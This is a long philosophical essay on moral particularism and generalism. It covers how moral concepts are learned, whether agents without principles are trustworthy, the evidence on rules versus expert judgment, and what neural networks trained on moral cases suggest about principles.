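These theories weaken premise 3, because they show how people could apply a word to new cases without detecting anything common to all of them. But the cases may still all have something in common. All birds descend from a common ancestor, for example, even though most people recognise them by their wings and beaks. The theories are also compatible with generalism. Rosch's relies on some measure of how similar a new case is to the typical ones, and Horty's relies on general defaults, so a generalist could try to write down the measure or the defaults.

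Jay Garfield doubts that creatures with our cognitive limits could learn the pattern unless it were short and clear, in which case somebody would presumably have stated it by now. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that we often pick up what we can't articulate. Most people can recognise an old school friend after twenty years without being able to say what they recognise in the face. Tsu replies that the three still have to explain how we pick up a pattern so complex and hard to articulate. This seems fair, though particularists similarly have to explain how anyone learns without a pattern.

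The last explanation is McDowell's own. He thinks that the acts we call pious or cruel may be united by how we respond to them. On this view, a child learns a moral word by coming to share the form of life of the people who use it. This describes something important about growing up in a community, but it doesn't fully explain Nadia's success, because we also need to know why people who share a form of life respond in the same way to cases that none of them has met before. Jackson, Pettit and Smith will say that something about those cases must be producing the response.

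### Jade

Jackson, Pettit and Smith press this point with the slogan "predication supervenes on nature", meaning that predicates apply because of how things are. We ask people who accept abortion but oppose infanticide what the difference is, and we ask people who oppose contraception as unnatural why they don't object to wearing spectacles. If right acts had no non-moral pattern, they argue, we would be applying one word consistently to what is at bottom just a mess, which they find incredible.

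Tsu's second reply is that we already apply other words to new cases without such a pattern. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition, but people apply the word consistently to both. All jade is either jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu thinks this common feature is too trivial to count. Similarly, even if stealing and killing were the only wrong acts, a principle that wrong acts are acts of either stealing or killing would not codify morality in any interesting sense.

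The example gives particularists limited help, because a word that covers exactly two minerals is easy to codify, and they need a word whose uses nobody could finish listing. Samples of the two minerals can also look alike, which might explain how one word came to cover both. Tsu admits this, but replies that things can be similar on one measure and dissimilar on another, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith must say which measure they mean before they can accuse anyone of grouping dissimilar things.

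It also isn't clear that their examples support a pattern. A particularist can agree that someone who accepts abortion but opposes infanticide has to name a relevant difference between the two. But that difference isn't a feature shared by all wrong acts. Consistency here requires only supervenience, which particularists already accept.

Games, birds and jade are not moral matters, which supports Väyrynen's argument that shapelessness, so far as it is plausible, has nothing in particular to do with morality or value. Very different bodies may be capable of pain, so for all we know, the states we call pain have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological terms. Philosophers of mind have not drawn dramatic conclusions from this. It is compatible with the popular view that a state is a pain because of the role it plays in a creature's life. Väyrynen sees no reason why shapelessness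 should have larger implications in ethics.

His diagnosis helps with the problem of learning, because a child can evidently learn the word "pain" whether or not pains share a physical pattern. But it makes shapelessness less useful to particularists. Psychologists can still make general claims about pain, such as that people tend to avoid what has hurt them, so long as they use psychological terms. Similarly, even if cruel acts have no non-moral pattern, it could still be true that cruelty always counts against an act.

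### How much does a wise person know?

McKeever and Ridge also argue that learning and judging require regularities, but their argument doesn't depend on what moral words mean. It starts from a premise particularists accept, that people sometimes know what is right or wrong in a particular case. They summarise the argument's two stages in their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Suppose you know that the pleasure of a picnic is a reason to go on it. McKeever and Ridge argue that this knowledge presupposes a default principle, which is roughly that if an act would be pleasant, and nothing else about the situation explains why that is not a reason to do it, then it is a reason to do it. This principle is hedged and leaves room for holism, but it still has content, because it implies that whenever a pleasure fails to count, something else must explain why.

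The second stage concerns practical wisdom, which McKeever and Ridge take to include a capacity to acquire moral knowledge reliably in a full range of new circumstances. A woman with this capacity might have to decide whether an unusual promise binds her. If endlessly many facts could disable a promise, or if they did so in no regular way, she could not reliably tell whether some unfamiliar feature of the situation had disabled this one. McKeever and Ridge conclude that a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and that a finite number of enablers and disablers affect them in regular ways. We could then replace the hedge in each default principle with a list of these enablers and disablers to get principles without exceptions. The wise person might grasp these principles implicitly and needn't recite them or deduce her verdicts from them, just as someone can reason well without thinking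 about the rules of logic.

An obvious objection is that the number of possible reasons seems infinite, since people can promise to do almost anything. If I promise to buy you a plaid cap, the fact that a cap is plaid becomes a reason to buy it. McKeever and Ridge answer that my only reason here is to keep my promise. A second reason to buy a plaid cap would add nothing to the first, and they think a reason with no weight isn't a reason. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts this, because the second reason might inherit weight from the first. But that wouldn't lengthen the list of basic reasons, so the objection does little to weaken the claim that a finite list underlies the rest.

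The more serious objections concern how much wisdom and knowledge the argument assumes. Schroeder argues that the second stage assumes too much wisdom. We regularly gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles, and he thinks we can explain a more modest kind of practical wisdom without exceptionless principles. Leibowitz regards moral wisdom as a skill that covers a wide range of cases but may fail in utterly new ones. Suppose a machine produced an exact copy of a woman, with all her memories. Someone could be wise about ordinary promises and have no idea whether the copy would have to keep the original's promises.

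Alan Thomas objects that McKeever and Ridge ask too much of knowledge. He says their argument seems to assume that people can know something only if they can rule out everything that could defeat it. I know that my bicycle is outside the library because I left it there an hour ago, even though I can't rule out that someone has stolen it. I may likewise know that I should meet a friend for lunch because I promised to, without checking a complete list of what could disable a promise.

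McKeever and Ridge can reply that they are describing an ideal person and asking what would best explain her reliability. But extending her wisdom to more cases strengthens the case for exceptionless principles while giving us less reason to think anyone is like her. If nobody is, the principles have no success to explain. For the wisdom people actually have, default principles may be all we need, and Väyrynen has argued that hedged principles are enough. Even modest wisdom seems to require some regularity, though, since nobody could learn to judge promises if what disabled them changed unpredictably from week to week.

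### Seeing what to do

Particularists have described the wise person's ability mainly in two ways, as perception and as a skill. On the perceptual model, which McDowell and McNaughton favoured, she sees that an act would be cruel, much as we might see that a little girl is shy. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, uses this example to show that such perception isn't passive, because people can see shyness only if they have acquired the concept, which takes experience of other people.

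Benedict Smith (not the Michael Smith who wrote with Jackson and Pettit) worries that particularists may be unable to explain how experience helps. Dancy tells us to look closely at the case before us and warns against looking away from it to decisions we made elsewhere. If reasons can change from case to case, it may seem that we can learn nothing about this case from earlier ones, and that moral knowledge is a series of disconnected glimpses. Onora O'Neill feared that particularists would be left with "mere, sheer perception". Smith thinks this is a caricature, because we can attend closely to the present case without attending only to it.

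Another problem with the model is that we often need to know whether an act would be right before anyone has done it. A man deciding whether to tell his sister what a friend has told him in confidence can't see the wrongness of something that hasn't happened. He has to judge which features of the act would count against it. Dancy has come to hold that our basic moral knowledge is knowledge of what is a reason for what, and that it is a priori, meaning it doesn't rest on observation. But the friend's wish for secrecy might not have been a reason if the facts had been different. Dancy therefore accepts that we can know a priori something that could have been false, which other philosophers find hard to believe.

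The analogy with perception is also compatible with principles. An expert chess player may simply see the best move, but McKeever and Ridge argue that even experts follow sophisticated rules. The analogy suggests at most that good judges don't consciously consult principles, which few generalists would deny.

Philosophers who prefer the skill model emphasise that a wise person also reasons and acts. Some compare moral skill with understanding a concept, which on Wittgenstein's view no rule fully captures. That comparison makes particularism true of every subject that uses concepts, including those with good rules, so it is no longer a distinctive claim about morality. Comparing moral skill with riding a bicycle has a different weakness, since a cyclist doesn't have to consider reasons or explain why she leaned.

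Dancy wrote in *Moral Reasons* that a virtuous person brings nothing to a new situation except "a contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters". McKeever and Ridge think that such an ability would be much inferior to judgment guided by principles. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that they may need a similar ability themselves, because they want people to revise their principles when new considerations come up. A further set of principles could guide these revisions, but people would then need a way to revise that set too. At some point, it seems, they must simply recognise that a consideration matters. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the ability mysterious in itself, but it doesn't explain how a child acquires it.

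### What past cases teach

Nate Jackson (2016) writes that if particularists couldn't make sense of moral education, that would be a serious objection to their view. Benedict Smith raises a related worry in *Perception and the myth of the moral given* (2011). If moral knowledge were a kind of seeing that nobody could put into words by appealing to principles, it might be very hard to understand how adults pass it on to children.

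Dancy has an account of how we learn from cases, which Nate Jackson describes in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016). Dancy's example is an argument about the Elgin Marbles, the ancient Greek sculptures in the British Museum. In the argument, a dishonest trustee sells part of an orphan's estate to a collector for too little and keeps the proceeds. When the orphan grows up and asks for his property, the collector seems to have some moral obligation to return it. The argument concludes by analogy that Britain ought to return the marbles to Greece. Dancy accepts that this is a reasonable way to argue and that particularists have to make sense of it.

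Dancy thinks generalists can't easily explain it either, if holism is true. The story of the orphan leaves out most of the background, so a feature that matters in it may not matter in the real dispute. To be sure that it does, we would already have to know that the case of the marbles has all the story's relevant features and no other relevant ones. But then, Dancy argues, we would know the moral make-up of the real case and wouldn't need the story. That conclusion is hasty, because a museum director could know every relevant fact about how the marbles reached London and still be unsure what to conclude from them, and the story might help her decide.

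On Dancy's account, a past or imagined case shows us what can matter. Experienced people bring a kind of checklist of features to look for to a new situation, and the story of the orphan adds one such feature, that the seller had no right to sell. They still have to work out which features matter this time. Dancy compares them to a mechanic whose years in garages help him diagnose the fault in the car he is repairing.

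He also compares moral knowledge with knowing the uses of the word "and". In "she fell ill and went home", the word suggests that she went home after falling ill, and in "one more word and I'm leaving" it helps to make a threat. Fluent speakers know a range of things that "and" can contribute to a sentence, and can usually tell which it contributes to a new one. In the same way, a person who understands promises knows the range of differences a promise can make. A generalist might answer that the uses of "and" have a common core, which context extends in regular ways, but children clearly don't need to have identified this core before they can use the word.

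Jackson thinks the checklist cannot explain everything we learn from cases. In the Bible, King David sleeps with Bathsheba and arranges for her husband to die in battle. The prophet Nathan then tells him about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb. David is furious with the rich man, and Nathan replies, "You are the man." David presumably already knew that it matters whether you take what belongs to someone else, so the story added nothing to his list, but it changed how he saw his own conduct. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, Jackson suggests that we can also use imagined cases to explore, testing what we think we know and changing the background against which we judge a situation. He argues that particularists can accept this.

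David Bakhurst thinks particularists should pay less attention to the metaphysics of reasons and more to how people become competent moral judges. Sandis thinks his combination of views makes moral education easier to understand, because parents can teach children always to be kind while leaving open which kind acts they should perform. This is plausible, but it depends on giving children something general to learn.

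Dancy's account is better at describing what an experienced judge can do than at explaining how she does it. Nadia can learn from a checklist that family ties can matter, but not whether they make the coach's decision unfair. The same ties give him a good reason to drive his son home from the match. The comparison with the mechanic is more informative, but it only partly supports Dancy. Experience helps mechanics because engines tend to go wrong in a limited number of ways, which an engineer could explain. If moral experience helps for a similar reason, new cases must resemble old ones in ways that a learner can pick up.

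Particularists can accept that learners need regularities that hold often enough to be useful, and that these may have exceptions nobody could list in full. Typical cases and defaults could then explain how Nadia judged the coach correctly, even if unfair acts have no feature in common. But this answer relies on regularities, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith thought it must, and it gives no assurance that she will also be right about cases unlike any she has met.

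## Is a person without principles less reliable or less trustworthy?

Even if no principle explains why acts are right or wrong, people might still do better to live by principles. McKeever and Ridge note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that particularists could consistently recommend principles as guides, as utilitarians do with the maxims of common sense, though they know of no particularist who has. Particularists tend to side with McNaughton, who called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". Their critics think people who took this view seriously would be hard to rely on and would find it too easy to make exceptions for themselves.

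### Patty and Gerry

Hooker argues that a shared morality should give people some assurance that others won't attack them, rob them or break promises to them. The law provides part of this assurance, but we don't want it to enforce the promises that husbands and wives make to each other. We depend on people's moral convictions in such matters.

Hooker imagines that Patty asks you to help bring in her crop now and promises to help with yours next month. Each of you will go bankrupt without the other's help. Next month, neither the threat of a lawsuit nor the loss of her reputation would be enough to make her keep her word, so you can rely only on her conscience. You have never met her and have no time to ask about her. You know only that she is determined to act morally and lives by her particularist beliefs. Hooker thinks this gives you little reason to trust her, because when the time comes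 she may decide, on the basis of any fact at all, that her promise counts for nothing.

Gerry offers you the same deal, and you can accept only one offer. He is a generalist of Ross's kind, who believes that breaking a promise always counts against an act, unless the promise was immoral or resulted from coercion or deception. He would break his promise to you to save the life or limb of someone close to him. A one-in-a-million risk would be too small and a one-in-two risk would be enough, but the threshold in between is unclear, and he would have to use his judgment. But he wouldn't abandon you to spend the week working for Oxfam, even if he could prevent more suffering there. Hooker concludes that you should make the deal with Gerry, because you know roughly what could keep him away.

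Many actual particularists keep their promises. Hooker says that some of his best friends think of themselves as particularists and that he would trust them completely. But he suspects that such people may be mistaken about which morality they follow, because they act just as a generalist would.

Hooker doesn't assume that Patty will make more moral mistakes than Gerry. Someone who thought breaking a promise was always wrong would be even more reliable than Gerry, but Hooker rejects that view as too implausible. He uses trust only to choose between views that are otherwise equally plausible. A critic could object that the truth about morality doesn't depend on what would happen if people believed it. Hooker accepts this for strange cases, such as one where a demon would make everyone miserable for believing the true view. In ordinary life, he thinks, it counts against a moral view if knowing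 that others accept it would make people much worse off. He admits that this argument will persuade only those who think one purpose of morality is to make people more likely to follow mutually beneficial practices.

The comparison between the two farmers is also unequal, because you know Gerry's principles but know only that Patty has none. If you knew only that Gerry lived by some principles, you couldn't rely on him either, because one of them might be that promises to strangers don't count. And if you knew that Patty thought promises almost always mattered, and that she had hardly ever met an exception, you might trust her nearly as much as Gerry. A particularist can hold such views, since Dancy claims only that morality doesn't depend on principles. Hooker could correctly reply that Patty might still treat some new fact as decisive next month, but that risk is much smaller than the one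 in his example.

### Can we predict someone who judges case by case?

Dancy answers that people can judge each case as it comes and still be predictable. We often predict what our friends will do by asking what they would think the situation called for. You may be sure that a friend will visit you in hospital, for example, without supposing that she has a principle about hospital visits. If the two of you see such situations in much the same way, you will usually be right.

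The method works less well with strangers, and Hooker is mainly concerned with trust between strangers. A stated rule can tell people what to expect from each other even when they would judge a case differently. Hooker therefore hopes we can find principles stated in concrete terms. If two farmers agree only to treat each other justly, and then a storm ruins one farmer's crop, they may have different ideas about what help the other owes.

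McKeever and Ridge find it plausible that someone who judges every case on its merits is less predictable than someone who has internalised a set of principles. But they point out that this argument is in tension with how generalists often defend principles, which is by hedging them and insisting that people apply them with judgment. If Gerry believed only that he should keep a promise unless something about the situation explained why he needn't, you would have to worry about him almost as much as about Patty, because you wouldn't know what he might accept as an explanation. Hooker avoids this problem by listing the exceptions, but a particularist can then look for one he has missed.

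Generalists therefore have to show that hedged principles and judgment together make people more predictable than judgment alone. This is partly an empirical question. You can predict from even a vague principle what Gerry will do if nothing unusual happens, and most months are fairly ordinary. But a particularist who thinks that promises count by default can give you the same assurance.

### Exceptions in one's own favour

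Owen has promised to help his sister move house on Saturday when a friend offers him a ticket to that day's cup final. He notes that she has two other helpers, that she once let him down, and that his team may never reach the final again. All of this is true, and he may sincerely conclude that this promise doesn't bind him, even though he would think badly of anyone else who treated a sister this way.

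Philosophers call this special pleading. Dancy distinguishes it from backsliding, in which Owen would admit that going to the match was wrong and go anyway. Backsliding doesn't worry him much. He sees little evidence that principles strengthen people's resolve. Even if they did, he points out, Owen would need that help only after deciding what was right, so it wouldn't show that the decision itself should rest on a principle. But Dancy takes special pleading seriously, because people can always find some difference between the act they are considering and a plain duty.

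Generalists think principles help because people can adopt them before their own interests are involved. If Owen had decided years ago to break promises to his family only in emergencies, he would now have to convince himself that a football match was an emergency. Stating principles publicly may also help. Once other people know Owen's principle, breaking it or adding a convenient exception can come to represent a lack of commitment to morality in general. McKeever and Ridge compare this with New Year's resolutions, citing evidence collected by George Ainslie that public resolutions help people stop smoking, apparently because the thought that one cigarette won't matter no longer weakens their resolve.

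Dancy replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the cure for poor moral judgment is "just better moral judgement". Owen should look at the reasons again, as hard as he can, and ask whether he is so different from other people that he may do what they may not. Dancy admits that this method is fallible, but says that appealing to principle is too.

Generalists worry that telling people to look again is unrealistic, given human nature. They seem to be right, because Owen will still want to go to the match when he looks again. He could also bend a principle, perhaps by persuading himself that he had only said he would try to come. But if his sister remembers what he used to say about promises, she can point out that he has changed his mind at a suspiciously convenient time. This is harder to do with someone who has never stated a general principle.

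A particularist can guard against bias in other ways. Owen could ask a friend who doesn't care about football. He could also adopt a strict rule because he knows he is biased, as a former smoker may refuse every cigarette without believing that each one would harm him. He would then be giving up principle abstinence, the advice not to rely on principles, but he could still deny that any principle explains why he should help his sister.

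### Does accountability need principles?

Stephen Darwall argues that we need principles to hold each other to account. On his view, moral obligations exist only if people can demand things of one another and answer for what they do, and this requires principles we can state publicly. He doesn't claim that moral reasons depend on accountability in the same way. McKeever and Ridge suggest we can read the argument as a defence of principles about obligation, or as practical advice. On the second reading, we should try to formulate shared principles because otherwise we would lose the respect for persons that is part of holding them to account.

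Particularists can agree that accountability matters but deny that it needs principles. If Owen goes to the match, his sister can remind him that he promised, that she turned down other help because of him, and that nobody forced him to offer. If he was ill, he can say so. They would be discussing the reasons in this case, and what might have strengthened or disabled them, without mentioning a principle about promises.

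They could also compare cases, as Dancy recommends in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, Owen's sister could ask what he would have thought if she had missed his wedding to go to a concert. The comparison gives him something to answer, though it doesn't prove he was wrong to go to the match.

This is a good description of how people criticise each other after the event, but Darwall's argument is more persuasive about what people can fairly demand beforehand. Suppose a hospital disciplines a nurse for revealing a patient's diagnosis to her brother. If the hospital has a published rule about confidentiality, the nurse could have known what it expected of him. If the managers decide only afterwards that the details of the case made his disclosure wrong, he can fairly complain that he had no warning. Hospitals therefore have good reason to publish rules. But we can blame someone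 for pushing an old man out of a queue even if nobody has published a rule against it, since people can know that this is wrong without one. To support Darwall's general claim, a generalist would have to show that such blame tacitly appeals to a principle, which particularists deny.

### Do principles make people inflexible?

Particularists, in turn, object to the practical effects of relying on principles. McNaughton calls inflexibility a "serious vice" and blames it partly on this reliance. Dancy describes a familiar sort of person who refuses to make an obviously correct decision because he can't see how to make it consistent with an earlier one. For example, a teacher might refuse to give a student with a cold more time for an essay. When another student asks for more time because her mother is in intensive care, he would like to agree, but he has always said that illness is no excuse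 for late work, and he can't think of a principle that distinguishes the two requests.

Dancy blames such mistakes on the assumption that what mattered in one case must matter in the next. He suggests that if we want to judge two similar cases differently, a generalist may demand a principle that distinguishes them, whereas a particularist may ask only for a reason. The mother's condition is a reason, so the teacher can give the second student more time without first working out a policy on illness.

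A generalist can reply that the teacher just has a bad principle, since following a good one doesn't require ignoring the details. But particularists also worry that principles distort how people see the details. A teacher who has learned to ask whether an illness is the student's own may hardly notice anything else about the request.

Dancy adds that being firm doesn't require principles, because someone can be fully convinced about a single case. If a stranger has collapsed and only you can call for help, you can be certain that you must call without relying on a rule. He thinks firmness is dangerous when it comes from principles, because people may cling to a distorted view of the case. This is a fair warning, but someone who judges case by case can be stubborn too. Owen, for example, may refuse to doubt that he is entitled to go to the match. To find out whether principles do more harm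 than good, we would have to compare the judgments of people who use them with those of people who don't.

### Do rules beat expert judgment?

In *Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making*, Zamzow (2015) looks for such evidence in other fields. She argues that people can learn to use rules with discernment, and that rule-based models tend to outperform even expert judgment. She then presents particularists with a dilemma. If they advise us not to use rules in any practical decision, their advice will make many of our decisions worse. If they object only to moral rules, they have to explain why moral rules are different. The second option would be awkward for Dancy, who has argued that moral reasons work in much the same way as other reasons.

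A major source of evidence is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 136 studies comparing two ways of predicting people's health and behaviour. In clinical prediction, an expert judges the information. In mechanical prediction, a formula or statistical procedure combines it. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. There was no substantial difference in the rest, so the experts did about as well or better in more than half of the studies. More experienced experts did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when the information included clinical interviews.

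Later reviews reached different results. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) examined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies of medical prognosis and found little difference in how well doctors and models could tell which patients would have a given outcome. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the median score was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated, meaning that of the patients they gave a 20% risk, for example, closer to 20% had the outcome. But only four studies compared calibration,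 and 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, help to explain how a formula can beat an expert. They analysed 35 studies in which researchers could replace an expert with a simple model of that expert's own judgments. Suppose that a doctor estimates the risk of heart disease from five facts about each patient. Researchers can work out how much weight she usually gives to each fact, and then apply those weights to every patient. Her own accuracy depends on several quantities:

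accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²)

Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighting of the facts predicts the disease, and Rₛ measures how consistently the doctor follows her own weighting. G measures how closely the predictions from her weighting match those from the best one. C measures how much the doctor correctly picks up that the weightings miss. The model of the doctor has an accuracy of G × Rₑ.

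If G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is 0, the doctor's accuracy is about 0.50 and the model's is 0.63. The model is more accurate because it applies her weights the same way every time. But if C is 0.4, her accuracy rises to about 0.68, which is higher than the model's. A particularist would expect good judges to have a high C, because they notice when a fact matters in an unusual way. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that the models did better overall, which suggests that what the experts noticed beyond the weightings usually didn't make up for their inconsistency.

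This is a serious challenge to the view that close attention to each case is bound to produce better judgments, but it carries over to morality only in part. In these studies, researchers could score the experts and the models against an outcome, such as whether a company went bankrupt or a patient became violent. There is no similar test of whether Owen should have gone to the match. We could score moral judgments against the verdicts of people we think wise, but particularists and generalists may disagree about who is wise, and a high score would show only that a rule agreed with those people. Kaufmann and Wittmann also found that the models had a larger advantage when the outcome was objective than when the standard was a subjective judgment or a test score. In one of their studies, for example, the standard for the severity of a patient's heart failure came from a single physician.

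The lack of an outcome also makes it hard to construct a good moral rule. Researchers can use records of past patients to find out how much weight a symptom deserves, but we have no such records for promises. The models also use a list of facts chosen in advance, which may leave out the part of moral judgment that particularists care about most, noticing that something unexpected matters.

Still, Zamzow's evidence gives particularists reason to be less confident. People who judge inconsistently when they can check their results may well do so when they can't, and moral judges seldom find out for certain that they were wrong. But many generalists face the same problem. Ross's principles have no fixed weights, so Gerry must use his own judgment to decide when a danger to his brother outweighs his promise to you. He may do this badly if people are bad at combining considerations in their heads.

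## Do neural networks show that judgment can do without principles?

The formulas that sometimes beat expert judges give each fact one fixed weight. An artificial neural network is a much larger formula in which one fact can change how another counts, and its designers don't have to decide in advance how any fact counts. They turn each case into a row of numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, passes the sums through one or more layers of simple "hidden" units, and produces a number that stands for a verdict, such as 1 for "permissible" and −1 for "impermissible". The weights start out random, so the early verdicts are arbitrary. During training, a program compares each verdict with the one people gave and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network usually gets most of its examples right, and often new cases too, although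 nobody has given it a rule about killing or lying.

Dancy thought neural networks might help particularists. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he rejects the argument that learning moral concepts from examples requires the examples to be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. According to Guarini, a philosopher who has trained networks on moral cases, Dancy suggested that networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A network uses rules to adjust its weights, but those rules have no moral content.

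Neural networks show that a learner can go from examples to verdicts on new cases without anyone stating a principle. This doesn't establish Dancy's view that moral judgment can do without principles, because the learner may have grasped them implicitly. McKeever and Ridge think wise people may do this, and a generalist can make the same claim about a network and look for the principles in its weights.

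### From old cases straight to a new one

In 2005 Gilbert Harman gave particularists a different kind of support by appealing to what statisticians call transduction. Nadia, the six-year-old who called the football coach unfair, would be using transduction if she went straight from the boy who pushed into the queue and the unequal slices of cake to a verdict on the coach. Forming a general view of what makes acts unfair and then applying it to him would be induction followed by deduction. She needs an answer only about the coach, but a general view has to be right about every case, including those she will never meet, and a few dozen examples may fit many different views.

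Harman pointed out that, according to statistical learning theory, transduction can be more effective than forming a generalisation first. He concluded that it can be reasonable to accept a moral judgment without basing it on an exceptionless principle, even a tacit one. He thought it was a difficult empirical question whether people ever reach moral judgments this way.

His argument is about what can justify a judgment, and it supports Dancy's appeal to networks less than it might seem to. Once trained, an ordinary network no longer needs its examples. Its fixed weights produce a verdict on any case it is given, which is more like having a general view than like comparing the coach with the boy in the queue.

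*Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* by Tsu discusses two generalist replies to particularists who appeal to connectionism, the theory that minds work like neural networks. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reject connectionism and defend a classical model on which we perceive moral features by applying rules. Tsu objects that their model can't explain typicality, the effect Rosch found with robins and penguins. Andy Clark finds connectionism plausible but thinks particularists draw the wrong lesson from it, because people need rules to solve moral problems together. If two sisters disagree about whether to tell their father his diagnosis, "we've never lied to him" gives them something to discuss. Tsu replies that Clark's rules merely summarise, so particularists can accept them. This seems right, though Clark's point still counts against anyone who recommends avoiding principles altogether.

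### Jack, Jill and the violinist

Guarini examined Dancy's suggestion with a small network called the Moral Case Classifier. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description adds motives and consequences drawn from lists of six and eight. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. It receives the description one phrase at a time, and another 24 units store the hidden units' previous values so that it can combine the phrases. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Training worked far better when he supplied a verdict on the case so far after each phrase than when he supplied only a final verdict.

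Some of the cases come from an argument about abortion by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagines that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thinks that you may disconnect yourself, and that a woman who is pregnant because of rape may have an abortion. Some people answer that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network on four examples in which someone escapes an imposed burden by allowing another to die, labelled permissible, and four in which someone escapes such a burden by killing, labelled impermissible. In testing, the network classified all 33 cases of allowing death for this purpose as permissible and all 33 cases of killing for it as impermissible.

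Guarini then looked for the features behind these verdicts. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although that bare case was not in its training set. He also tested a case in which Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped a burden, replacing the verb with an input the network had never received. The network classified this case as permissible. He concluded that in this network killing counts against an act, escaping a burden counts in favour, and killing outweighs escaping a burden.

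Guarini found further evidence in the hidden units. Their 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, where nearby points represent similar cases. Along the direction in which the cases vary most, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents move a case towards the impermissible side. Self-defence, escaping a burden and relieving extreme suffering move it the other way. By his measure of distance, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network's output was "impermissible". He suggests that the two features keep their polarity throughout the network, but escaping the burden weighs more in the hidden layer and killing weighs more at the output. This would be a simple model of someone who feels the force of Thomson's comparison and still rejects her conclusion.

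Guarini thinks these results are evidence against Dancy's view. If killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why adding either feature consistently moves a case in one direction. The network's behavior is easier to explain if it contains implicit contributory principles, which allow a feature's weight to vary but not its polarity.

This is good evidence against indivisible wholes, but Dancy's holism doesn't require them. He thinks a fact can make its own contribution in each case, and that this contribution can change direction from one case to another. The features Guarini describes, such as killing, revenge and relieving extreme suffering, are also among the least likely to change direction. If each feature always counts the same way in the training verdicts, a network will learn that pattern. A better test of holism would include features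 that do change direction, such as pleasure, which can be innocent or sadistic.

One of Guarini's results even helps Dancy's case. He gave the network no information about which cases were similar, and it developed a measure of similarity as a by-product of learning the verdicts. He notes that we don't tell children in great detail which things are similar either. This answers part of the charge that a particularist can't explain how people learn, though it leaves open whether the similarities follow a principle.

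### Principles short enough to use

Guarini's more general argument relies on the idea of a surveyable standard, one short and simple enough for a person to use as a premise in practical reasoning. "A promise counts in favour of keeping it, unless someone obtained it by force or fraud" is surveyable. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini 2010) gives the example of an unsurveyable principle that fills a thousand volumes of an encyclopaedia, though Guarini suspects that even one volume would be too long.

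Guarini accepts that reasons depend on context, but thinks they can depend on it to different degrees. If the list of enablers and disablers for promises is surveyable, we can state when a promise counts in favour of an act, even if nobody could list everything that makes it count more or less. If the list is unsurveyable, there may still be a true principle about promises, but nobody could use it to decide what to do. His compromise is that context matters a great deal, but people can still reason with contributory principles.

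His test is useful because it separates two claims that particularists often make together: that a principle would have to be very long, and that there is no principle at all. But he points out that what people can survey depends on their brains and could change with evolution or implants. A machine might also be able to use a principle far too long for us. He calculates that the 200 million lines of code in one computer operating system would fill about a thousand volumes. So an unsurveyable principle would be a poor guide for human beings, but it could still explain why acts are right or wrong.

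### Finding principles with a network's help

In 2019 researchers used a network to improve a list of principles. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, analysed about 12.5 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a driverless car should kill. In these decisions an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The researchers' rule-based model gave each group a value:

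value of a group = sum of the weights of its members + sum of the weights of the principles that apply to it

The model predicted that players were more likely to save a group the higher its value was relative to the other group's. The first version with principles had two, a preference for not swerving and a preference for pedestrians crossing legally. The researchers fitted the weights to 80% of the decisions and tested the models on the rest.

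| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally, animals included | 57.1% |
| One weight for people and another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each kind of character | 73.2% |
| Separate weights and two principles | 76.3% |
| Separate weights and eight principles | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

To improve on the two principles, the researchers looked for dilemmas in which the network did much better than the rule-based model. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally and a cat is crossing legally. Players saved the woman 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%, but the rule-based model predicted only 41% because it gave too much weight to her illegal crossing and to the need to swerve. The researchers inferred that players care much less about legality and swerving when the choice is between people and animals. They found a similar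 pattern when the two groups differed only in age. Both patterns matched categories that the game's designers had used to construct dilemmas, so the researchers added all six of those categories as principles, which nearly closed the gap between the rule-based model and the network.

Generalists can take some encouragement from this, since a short list of principles did almost as well as a network. But the new principles had exceptions too. Players favoured people over animals much less strongly, and perhaps not at all, when all the people were criminals. The researchers planned to add this exception and repeat the process. A particularist would expect the list to keep growing, but a generalist can point out that six more principles added less than one percentage point, which left little for later ones to explain.

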